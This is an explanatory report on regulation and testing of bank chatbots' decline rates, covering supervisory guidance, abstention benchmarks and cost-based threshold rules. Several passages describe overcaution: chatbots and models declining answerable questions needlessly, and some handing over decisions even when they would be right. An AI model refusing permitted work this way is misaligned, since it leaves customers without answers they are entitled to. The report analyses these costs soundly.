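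The US Treasury has backed a much more detailed scheme, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the Treasury issued it in February with a shared AI vocabulary, the first two of six planned resources. The framework is voluntary and contains 230 control objectives. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Lowenstein, 2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that examiners will nonetheless build their inspections around it, asking where each control operates, who owns it and what evidence shows that it works. The forecast comes from lawyers who advise banks on such matters, though previous technology standards did follow a similar path. If they are right, a bank would need a named owner for its decline threshold and test results to support the threshold.

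Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes this as the states beginning to define AI oversight. Like the OCC's framework, these materials are meant for examiners, so they show a bank what to have ready but don't set a required result.

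Most banks buy their language models, and new federal guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers isn't final. Four agencies proposed it, and in November they gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). SR 26-2 also has a section on suppliers, though it doesn't apply to generative models. It advises banks to validate and monitor a supplier's product even when the supplier withholds its code and data. Measuring declines is one of the easier ways to do that, since without seeing any code a bank can put the same 500 questions to the old and new versions of a model and compare which ones each declines.

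### The dispute over leaving out generative AI

Critics of the April guidance mostly accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but they object that the agencies put nothing in its place. *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), summarised by RealClearMarkets, argues that the rulebook no longer covers what banks do, because the agencies have excluded generative AI just as banks are adopting it.

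*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an essay in the trade newspaper American Banker, gives the fullest version of this argument. It recalls the valuation models that banks relied on before the 2008 crisis, which were confidently wrong while too few people questioned them. The essay agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it argues that examiners can still use their general safety and soundness powers to ask a bank how it tests and challenges its AI, and that banks now have less help preparing an answer. It also cites supplier contracts that cap liability at twelve months of fees and new insurance terms that let insurers exclude generative AI, so a bank may bear most of the cost of a mistake itself.

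Some politicians want tighter federal oversight. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). That request was about security threats, but the same policies could affect an examiner who finds a badly tested chatbot.

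Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defends the exclusion in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026). She argues that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose, and that a fast-changing technology may need a different approach. In the meantime, she expects banks to rely on their other risk-management and governance practices. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also thinks examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

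In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, argues that uncertainty about how the old guidance, SR 11-7, applied was a barrier to adopting generative AI, and that regulators should concentrate on outcomes. For a chatbot, that could mean looking at how many customers received wrong answers or needless declines, and paying less attention to whether the validation report has the right sections.

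Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the critics' practical point that banks still have to manage these risks, and the agencies say much the same in their own footnote. The two sides disagree about whether banks will do so without detailed guidance. Figures on whether banks have tested their chatbots more or less since April would help most, but neither Bowman's speech nor the American Banker essay offers any.

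The exclusion changed less for decline rates than the argument implies, because SR 11-7 never set an error limit or a decline rate either. The more serious loss is the expectation that someone independent would review whatever limit a bank chose. The OCC's November framework partly restores that expectation for national banks by including independent challenge, and the states' guide gives their examiners a reference. Neither replaces the common guidance that once covered banks under all three federal agencies.

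### Outside the United States

Other countries have been readier to include language models in their guidance on models, but they don't set rates either.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and it sets expectations rather than rules. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it is broad enough to cover a system that produces text. A British bank in this group should therefore expect to put a customer chatbot on its list of models and have someone independent validate it, whereas an American bank could follow SR 26-2 closely without doing either.

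Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) comes closest to setting a rate. Its November 2024 circular deals specifically with generative AI language models at brokers, fund managers and other licensed firms. It treats giving clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and for those uses it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it. A firm that follows the circular therefore can't skip this review when the model's confidence signal is high, though reviewers can use the signal to decide which drafts need the most attention.

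The SFC also expects firms to test the whole system, including the language model, document retrieval and filters. A test of the model alone would miss retrieval errors.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all the financial institutions it regulates. The guidelines cover generative AI and agents. Firms would be expected to list their uses of AI, assess how material each one is, and apply controls to match, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. They would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines are final. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's risk.

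Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to banks and insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI methods. Canadian firms therefore know in advance what their supervisor will expect of a chatbot, but they must still choose the chatbot's error limit themselves.

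The EU's AI Act is the only text here that is itself binding law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A chatbot that explains card fees is outside that category, but one that asks about a customer's income and debts and estimates whether they would qualify for a loan could well be in it. The same conversation can also amount to a credit decision under American law.

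The Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose, but it doesn't say what the thresholds should be. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in its instructions. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance*, a software vendor's page, reports that a deal reached in May 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027. A lender should confirm the date in the published law.

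The table compares the main texts as they apply to a chatbot that answers customers.

| Text | Force | Covers the chatbot? | Closest thing to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance | No, except perhaps a separate confidence model | The bank's own performance thresholds |
| OCC examiner framework (US) | For examiners; sets no expectations for banks | Yes | Thresholds scaled to the consequences of failure |
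| FINRA 2026 report (US) | Suggestions; existing rules still bind | Yes, at brokers | Tests of accuracy and reliability, with no pass mark |
| PRA SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectations | Probably, at banks with approved capital models | Independent validation, with no set error rate |
| SFC circular (Hong Kong) | Supervisory expectations | Yes, at licensed firms | Human review of all investment advice |
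| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Controls scaled to materiality |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Takes effect in May 2027 | Yes | The firm's own limits |
| AI Act high-risk duties (EU) | Binding law; start date deferred under the 2026 deal | Only if it assesses credit or certain insurance risks | Thresholds defined before testing |

### What a validator can apply to declining

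A validator is the person or team that tests a model independently of those who built it. Even where SR 26-2 doesn't cover a language model, a validator can still use its methods. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework treats some of SR 26-2's principles as potentially instructive for AI.

The validator can begin with the system's stated purpose, which should be specific enough to test. A useful statement might be that the chatbot answers questions about card fees from the current price list, refers every disputed payment, and makes no investment recommendations. "Answer customer questions" is too vague. The validator can then write questions the chatbot should answer and others it should decline for each reason, and check whether it does. The bank can also use the statement to tell when it needs new tests. SR 26-2 advises extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original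 use, so adding mortgages to this chatbot should trigger new tests even if it has answered card questions well for a year.

The business team should set its limits before it sees the test results. Suppose it runs the test, finds that 3.8% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and then adopts a limit of 4%. The chatbot was certain to pass, because the team chose the limit to fit the result. If the team had committed to 2% in advance, it would have had to raise the threshold, improve the document search or explain why 3.8% was acceptable. The validator should also ask for a limit on needless declines, so that the team can't meet its error limit simply by raising the threshold.

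Banks sometimes want to launch a model before validation is complete. SR 26-2 allows this in urgent cases and suggests restricting the model's use or watching it more closely. A bank could launch a chatbot with a narrow scope and a high threshold, then lower the threshold as evidence builds up. The validator should insist on a date for reviewing the threshold. Otherwise the cautious setting may become permanent, and customers will keep getting declines that nobody has justified.

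Once the chatbot is in use, the validator can check that the bank monitors how often it makes errors and how often it declines to answer, separately for each important group of questions. The monitoring plan should also state what happens when a figure crosses its limit, who decides, and how quickly that person can suspend the chatbot or send its questions to staff.

Independent challenge is the hardest part to carry over, because the people who know the chatbot best often have a stake in its decline rate. A team whose bonus depends on reducing calls to staff will tend to favour a low threshold, while a compliance team blamed for wrong answers but not for unhelpful ones will favour a high one. SR 26-2 warns about such conflicts between the people who develop models and those who validate them. A validator who reports to neither team can rerun the test at several thresholds and show the board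 how many wrong answers and needless declines each would produce. The validator also needs enough authority to delay the launch if the team can't justify the threshold it chose.

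## How often current models decline when left to themselves

A firm needs to know how often its model declines without a threshold before a validator can judge one. Among leading models tested in autumn 2026, one gave wrong answers to 4% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, and another to 59%. Both mostly declined the rest. Replacing one model with another could therefore sharply change a bank's decline rate, even if the bank changes nothing else.

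### When the model doesn't know a fact

Those figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a company that compares AI models. The test's 3,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each model gets one attempt at each question. It answers in its own words and has no tools, so it can't look anything up.

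The test's best-known result is its "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declines. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

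Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it got wrong or declined, so it does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. One gets 80 right and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The other gets 40 right and declines 50, so its rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. The first model has the higher rate even though it misled the user no more often and gave twice as many right answers.

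The published figures for three of the models are enough to calculate the selective error rate, the share of answered questions that the model got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 4.6% of all questions. So it gave about 5 wrong answers for every 58 right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 48. If it answered half of the remaining questions wrongly and declined the rest, it must have answered about 65% of all questions correctly.

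| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

The counts are rounded, and the last column treats partial answers as declines because Artificial Analysis's summary doesn't separate them.

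Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and about 3 more wrong ones. Opus gives 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Opus's additional answers do more harm than good if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, so a bank might well prefer Carbon on these questions even though Opus gets more right. But these results reflect the models' default behavior. If Opus's wrong answers tend to come with a low confidence signal, having it decline below a confidence threshold could remove many of them and leave most of the right answers.

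The test measures what a model can answer from memory, and business is only one of its six subject areas. A bank's chatbot should be reading the price list or the customer's contract, so these results don't show how a model would perform at a bank. A model that guesses freely from memory might behave well when given the right document. The result is more worrying when the search finds nothing, because the model then has only its memory.

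Scores from before October 2026 aren't comparable with these either. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result.

### When the question leaves something out

A customer may ask what it costs to leave a mortgage early but not say which mortgage. More knowledge would not enable a model to answer this, so it has to detect that the question leaves out necessary information.

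Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, tested this with finance questions in the style of professional exams, in English and Chinese. They started with 1,178 complete questions and made 842 more by removing a fact or assumption needed to reach a single answer, such as the accounting standard or the method of valuing a company. None of the 15 models they tested is current; the newest were from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 series.

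In one example, the original question gives the expected fall in a bond's yield as 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised question leaves out that number and asks the model to choose it from a list. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. When the researchers replaced 25 in the list with "none of the above", the model replied that it couldn't answer but still chose 20.

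RealFin uses that replacement to measure declining. The instructions require a letter, so a model can't reply that information is missing, and only "none of the above" counts as declining. The table shows how often some of the models failed to choose it. In most of these cases the model presumably picked another option, though a few replies may have been unusable.

| Model | English questions | Chinese questions |
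|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B (a small finance model) | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 series | 27% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1-mini | 32% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 64% |

The five general-purpose models in the study answered anyway about 34% of the time in English and 60% in Chinese. A bank that serves customers in several languages should test in each language, since a safe result in English may not hold in the others.

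The exact percentages may be unreliable. One published example of a question with a missing premise asks at what level a partnership must be taxed to qualify for pass-through taxation. The reference answer is the individual partner, which seems right without further information. Once the researchers remove that option, "none of the above" is the correct answer, and a model that chooses it hasn't declined anything. The table also leaves out three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B. Their scores were identical to two decimal places with and without the "none of the above" option, in both languages, which two separate tests would be very unlikely to produce.

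RealFin's other headline figures don't measure declining. GPT-5.1-mini scored 89% in English on questions with a premise removed but the original answer still listed, compared with 81% on the complete questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the answer to the original question, even though the shortened question is supposed to no longer justify that answer. A high score could mean that the model guessed well or that the question was still answerable.

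Dai and colleagues also checked whether models declined for the right reason. Fin-R1-7B chose "none of the above" for 84.5% of the English questions but correctly identified the missing premise for only 42.5%. XuanYuan3-70B, a finance model with ten times as many parameters, declined just as often but identified the missing premise for only 8.4%. Both models reported average confidence above 90 out of 100. The difference would matter to a customer because a chatbot that can identify what is missing, such as the date when the fixed rate began, can ask for it. Otherwise, it can do little except decline or refer the customer to someone else.

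### Whether reasoning makes models decline less

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that working through a problem at length before replying, as many recent models do, makes them worse at noticing missing information. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 sets. Some questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion, were out of date or left out something essential. For example, a dog owner gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

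The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or answering only part of the question. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. Among Meta's Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

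To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning improved their accuracy on solvable problems but generally made them abstain even less.

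The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, both built on open models from 2024. Other tests of how often newer reasoning models decline don't show a simple pattern. In RealFin, the GPT-5.2 series and DeepSeek-R1 declined far more often on the Chinese questions than the general-purpose models did, though these weren't matched pairs. Gemini 4 Argon, run at a high reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Reasoning doesn't inevitably make a model guess, but a firm should test the setting it plans to use rather than assume that a higher one will make its chatbot more careful.

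Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A firm's system prompt can therefore make its model's decline rate differ from any published figure, even before the firm sets a threshold.

### Needless declines

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% on AA-Omniscience and a perfect score on RealFin's "none of the above" test. Artificial Analysis guards against this with its net score, which would be zero for such a model. RealFin has no comparable check, because it never adds "none of the above" to the complete questions.

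Some finance tests deliberately reward refusal. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) introduces CNFinBench, a finance test that includes a task made up of disguised illicit requests. The grader's instructions state that "refusal is the only correct and compliant behavior". That is reasonable for a request to help hide stolen money, but a high score on this task alone doesn't show whether the model would also refuse a customer who asks how banks detect stolen money.

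AbstentionBench includes answerable questions, and its results on needless declines are encouraging. Models generally had high precision, meaning that when they abstained, they were usually right to. But precision depends heavily on the mix of questions. If 90 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model declines all 100, its precision is 90%, even though it needlessly declined all 10 answerable questions. Most of a bank's customers ask answerable questions, so the bank should instead measure the share of answerable questions that its chatbot declines.

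FinanceBench, a test published in 2023 by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, shows how a single number can hide the difference between wrong answers and refusals. It has 10,231 questions about listed companies. The researchers tried 16 combinations of models and document-handling methods on 150 of the questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo, using a document search system, answered incorrectly or refused 81% of the time. That figure is now out of date, because the model is several generations old. It was also a poor guide to risk at the time, because a system that refuses most questions needs a better document search, while one that invents most of its answers shouldn't be used with customers at all.

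Newer tests resemble customer service more closely. In τ³-Banking, which Artificial Analysis also runs, a model has to search a large collection of documents and take several steps to resolve a banking customer's problem. A bank using such a test should still separate failures where the model did the wrong thing from those where it gave up.

To test for needless declines, a firm needs harmless questions that sound risky. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a general test of safety, security and privacy, describes how to generate them. The questions should be natural, mostly 8 to 15 words long, and use sensitive terms that might trigger a false refusal. They shouldn't explain why the person is asking, because real users seldom do. A bank could adapt this with questions such as "How do banks spot money laundering?", "Can I take out £9,000 in cash tomorrow?" and "What happens to my dad's account now he's died?"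 A chatbot that declines these may be reacting to a word such as "laundering" rather than to the question.

### Why the figures don't compare

A model's reported hallucination rate can vary widely between tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis puts the rate at 50%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because tests can use the term "hallucination rate" for quite different measurements.

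The same model's decline rate can change several times over depending only on the share of questions that are unanswerable. A model that declines 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones would decline 70% of the time on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, and about 38% of the time if half were unanswerable. At a bank where only 1 question in 20 is unanswerable, it would decline about 8% of the time, and more than half of those declines would be needless.

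The tests also differ in what they count as declining. Suppose a chatbot replies, "It's usually 3%, but check your contract." AbstentionBench might well count this as an abstention because of the caveat. A test of factual accuracy would probably grade the 3% as right or wrong, and RealFin would accept only a letter as an answer.

Grading errors can also distort measured abstention rates. AbstentionBench uses a small language model to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If its mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a model that truly abstained on 10% of questions would appear to abstain on nearly 20%. This grader can still detect large differences between models, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a bank's chatbot has met a limit of 2%.

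### Testing a firm's own questions

A firm can use published results to decide which models to try, but it needs its own test to find out how often each one declines. It should test the whole system, with the same instructions, documents and reasoning setting that customers will get. It should take questions from real customer enquiries, deliberately include rare subjects where mistakes are costly, and add both harmless questions that sound risky and questions the chatbot must not answer. Running each question several times is worthwhile because a model may answer on one run and decline on the next.

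RealFin's idea of removing a necessary fact works well here, as long as someone checks that the question really has become unanswerable. A mortgage lender could take 200 questions about early repayment charges and run each twice, once with the customer's contract available and once without it. Staff then grade the answers, including the drafts that the chatbot withheld. They count any charge quoted without the contract as an error, even if it happens to be right, because the chatbot had no evidence for it. The results might look like this:

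| Outcome | Contract available | Contract removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 172 | 0 |
| Answered wrongly or without evidence | 8 | 50 |
| Declined, though the draft was right | 14 | 0 |
| Declined for good reason | 6 | 150 |

Across both columns, the chatbot gave 230 answers, of which 58 were errors, a selective error rate of 25%. But half of the test questions lacked a contract, which would be unusual in practice. If 10% of real questions lacked a contract, the chatbot would answer 835 of 1,000 customers and make 61 errors, a rate of about 7%. It would decline to answer the other 165 customers, 63 of them needlessly.

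The lender can also use these results to decide what to fix first. If it found most of the missing contracts, so that only 2% of questions lacked one, then with the same model and no threshold, the error rate would fall to about 5% and the decline rate would fall from 16.5% to about 11%.

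## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and referrals

A lender that has tested its chatbot knows roughly how often the chatbot is right about each kind of question. To decide which questions the chatbot should answer, the lender also needs to know the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of having an employee reply instead. C. K. Chow showed how to combine these figures in his 1970 paper on pattern-recognition systems, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

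### Chow's rule

Let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer, *R* the cost of referring a question to a person, and *p* the probability that the system's answer is right. A right answer costs nothing. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. A referral costs *R* however good the withheld answer was. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *R*

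Dividing by *W* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *R*/*W*

The right-hand side is the threshold for answering. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. If a referral costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should answer every question.

The system doesn't need to know the exact probability that an answer is right. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

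### An example with 10,000 questions

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month that it is allowed to answer. It gets 99% of 7,000 easy questions right, 95% of 2,000 medium ones and 70% of 1,000 hard ones. A wrong answer costs $200. A referral costs $8, which is ten minutes of staff time at $48 an hour. The chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 8/200, or 96%, so it should answer the easy questions and refer the rest to staff.

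| Chatbot answers | Wrong answers | Cost of errors | Referrals | Cost of referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 70 | $14,000 | 3,000 | $24,000 | $38,000 |
| Easy and medium | 170 | $34,000 | 1,000 | $8,000 | $42,000 |
| Everything | 470 | $94,000 | 0 | $0 | $94,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | 10,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The cheapest policy declines 3,000 questions, or 30%, even though the chatbot would have answered 2,600 of them (87%) correctly. If the bank grades the withheld drafts, a manager who sees that 87% may well conclude that the threshold is far too high.

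Whether an 87% share of needless declines is wasteful depends on the costs of errors and referrals. To avoid one error on the medium questions, staff have to take 20 of them, 19 of which the chatbot would have got right. Those 20 referrals cost $160 and the error would have cost $200, so the bank saves $40. If an error cost less than $160, referring these questions would lose money, even though the share of needless declines would still be 87%.

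### When staff make mistakes too

Chow's rule treats a referral as a fixed cost, which assumes that the person who takes the question is always right, or at least equally reliable on every question. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that this is a special case of a more general problem, in which the decision to refer should depend on how well the other decision-maker will do. In their example, a program is poor at recognising one type of melanoma but the doctor it works with is even worse, so the program should make the diagnosis even though its confidence is low.

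If staff err at rate *h*, a referral costs *R* + *hW*. The system should then answer when (1 − *p*)*W* < *R* + *hW*, or

*p* > 1 − *h* − *R*/*W*

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the same idea for a pair of models, where the first model passes a question to the second if the expected reduction in error is worth more than the cost of passing it on.

If staff are wrong 2% of the time, the bank's threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.94, and each referral costs $12 once their errors are counted. Answering only the easy questions then costs $50,000, while answering the medium ones too costs $46,000. The best decline rate therefore drops from 30% to 10%, even though the chatbot and the cost of an error haven't changed. At the lower rate, customers get 190 wrong answers a month from the chatbot and staff together, instead of 130. But avoiding the extra 60 would take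 another 2,000 referrals, at $267 per error.

The choice reverses when the staff error rate exceeds 1%. Few banks are likely to know their staff's error rate that precisely, so grading a sample of staff replies may be more useful than another round of chatbot testing.

Human accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as eventually falling with the number of cases a person has taken on, so the decline rate can itself affect *h*. Suppose the bank's staff err 0.5% of the time when they take 1,000 questions a month, but 2% of the time when they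 take 3,000. At the lower error rate, referring the medium questions appears to cut the cost from $43,000 to $41,000, but at the higher rate caused by the extra work, the cost is $50,000.

The timing of a referral matters too. In a field experiment reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba's customer-service staff took over chats from an AI agent. When they took over because a question was beyond the agent's abilities, staff took longer but matched the service quality of chats that people had handled from the start. They were much less effective when they took over after monitoring software had detected that the customer was frustrated. A chatbot that tries three times before referring a customer may therefore leave staff with a harder job.

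Some systems refer questions to a second model before a person sees them, so the threshold calculation also needs that model's error rate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that a second stage improved the overall accuracy of every model they tested but overturned 4–5% of the verdicts that were initially correct.

### Turning the bar into a threshold

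The bar applies to the real chance of being right, which may differ from the score a model produces. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested the rule on 47,837 IT support tickets. Sending a ticket to the right team cost nothing, having a person sort it cost 1 and sending it to the wrong team cost 5, so the bar was 0.80. Yet a simple trained classifier had its lowest cost, 0.47 per ticket, with a threshold of 0.60 on its own score, compared with 0.56 for a threshold of 0.80 and 0.76 for sending every ticket automatically.

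The classifier's scores understated its accuracy. Gupta's results imply that it was right about 85% of the time when its score was between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of the time when its score was between 0.50 and 0.60. Its accuracy therefore crossed 80% at a score of roughly 0.60. Gupta found that threshold by trying several thresholds on one set of tickets, then measured the costs on another set.

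Overconfidence causes the opposite mistake. If the bank's chatbot overstates its chances of being right by 3 points, a threshold of 0.96 works like one of 0.93, so the chatbot answers the medium questions. With error-free staff, the bank then pays $42,000 instead of $38,000. A bank can correct the scores or set a separate threshold for each type of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and argued for separate thresholds. In the worked example in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the two remedies saved almost the same amount, so the main difference was whether to maintain one number or a table of them.

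Under this rule, a model sometimes has to decline everything. Gupta also gave the tickets to four small or older language models, each prompted in two ways. In seven of the eight set-ups, the corrected confidence scores never reached 0.80, so a person had to sort every ticket. No other threshold could have made these seven usable. Before correction, one of them had a confidence score of 100% on every ticket but got only 46% right. The models saw only the category names and at most a few examples of each, so a better prompt or a current model might well have done better.

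A model that decides when to ask for help applies its own threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions about loan applications, hotel bookings, online comments and films. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which the model would hand over half of its decisions. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, which implies that they would hand over most decisions even if they were certain to be right.

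If an error costs four times as much as a referral, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 75%. Telling models the costs helped some of them choose between answering and referring. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time without this information, 76% with it and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved by only two percentage points unless it reasoned at length. Developers can also build the cost ratio into the scoring rule they use in training, but a bank that knows its costs can apply the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, so that it knows which threshold is in use.

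### Errors with very different costs

If a bank uses a single *W* of $200, it counts a wrong branch opening time as just as bad as a wrong mortgage charge. The rule doesn't require a single value. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of declining depends on the input, and a bank can let the cost of an error vary in the same way.

Suppose that among the 2,000 medium questions, errors on 1,900 cost $100 each and errors on the other 100 cost $2,100 each. The average is still $200. With staff who err 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.90 for the first group and about 0.98 for the second, so the chatbot should answer the 1,900 and refer the 100. Referring those 100 raises the bank's overall decline rate only from 10% to 11%, but it cuts the cost of the medium questions from $20,000 to $14,500, a larger saving than a big change in the rate alone would bring.

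Very large, rare losses are harder to include. If one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a loss of $2 million, perhaps because a business customer relies on it in a large transaction, the average cost of an error rises by $200 and *W* doubles to $400. The bar rises from 0.94 to 0.96, and the bank should refer the medium questions after all. But at 170 chatbot errors a month, the bank would see such a loss only about once in five years. It has roughly an 80% chance of finding none in a year of records and setting *W* at $200.

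Even a correct average may be a poor guide here, because Chow's rule minimises expected cost whether or not the firm could survive a bad month. One outdated price list can also lead the chatbot to give a thousand customers the same wrong answer. The firm would do better to identify the questions that could lead to a very large loss, and either take them out of the chatbot's scope or have two people check the reply. Raising *W* for every question would also send easy ones to staff, and however high *W* is, those referrals aren't worthwhile, because staff are wrong 2% of the time and would make more mistakes on those questions than the chatbot does.

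### Who pays for the error

A firm can easily leave its customers' losses out of *W*. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines the price of an error as the smallest sum that would leave the organisation using the model indifferent between suffering the error and receiving the money. That definition suits a company whose errors hurt only itself, but a bank's customer may lose hundreds of pounds and never complain, so the bank may not count the loss.

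Suppose the customer bears $180 of the $200 cost of an error and the bank bears $20. If the bank counts only its own loss, and staff err 2% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.58 and the chatbot answers everything, including the hard questions it gets wrong 30% of the time. Compared with referring the hard questions, this saves the bank $2,400 a month but costs customers an extra $50,400 a month.

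The bank should therefore use the full $200. In the UK it would struggle to defend a lower figure, since the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The compensation a firm pays is a poor measure of that harm, as the £100 award in the buy-to-let case showed. The same principle applies to referrals, so if customers spend an hour waiting for a person, their time belongs in *R*, which lowers the threshold.

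### When staff are busy

The $8 cost per referral assumes that someone is free to take it. Suppose the bank has three people answering referrals, each handling six an hour, for 176 working hours a month. With 1,000 referrals a month, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under half a minute. With 3,000, the average wait is about 57 minutes. At 3,200, questions arrive faster than the three can answer them, so the queue keeps growing. A fourth person would cut the wait at 3,000 referrals to about four minutes.

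The bank therefore has to choose the decline rate and the number of staff together. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, argues for this using the same queueing model. It requires the system to refuse an action if no person can review it while it is still reversible. That rule makes sense for a doubtful payment, but not for a question the bank has to answer by a deadline, because refusing could make the bank miss the deadline.

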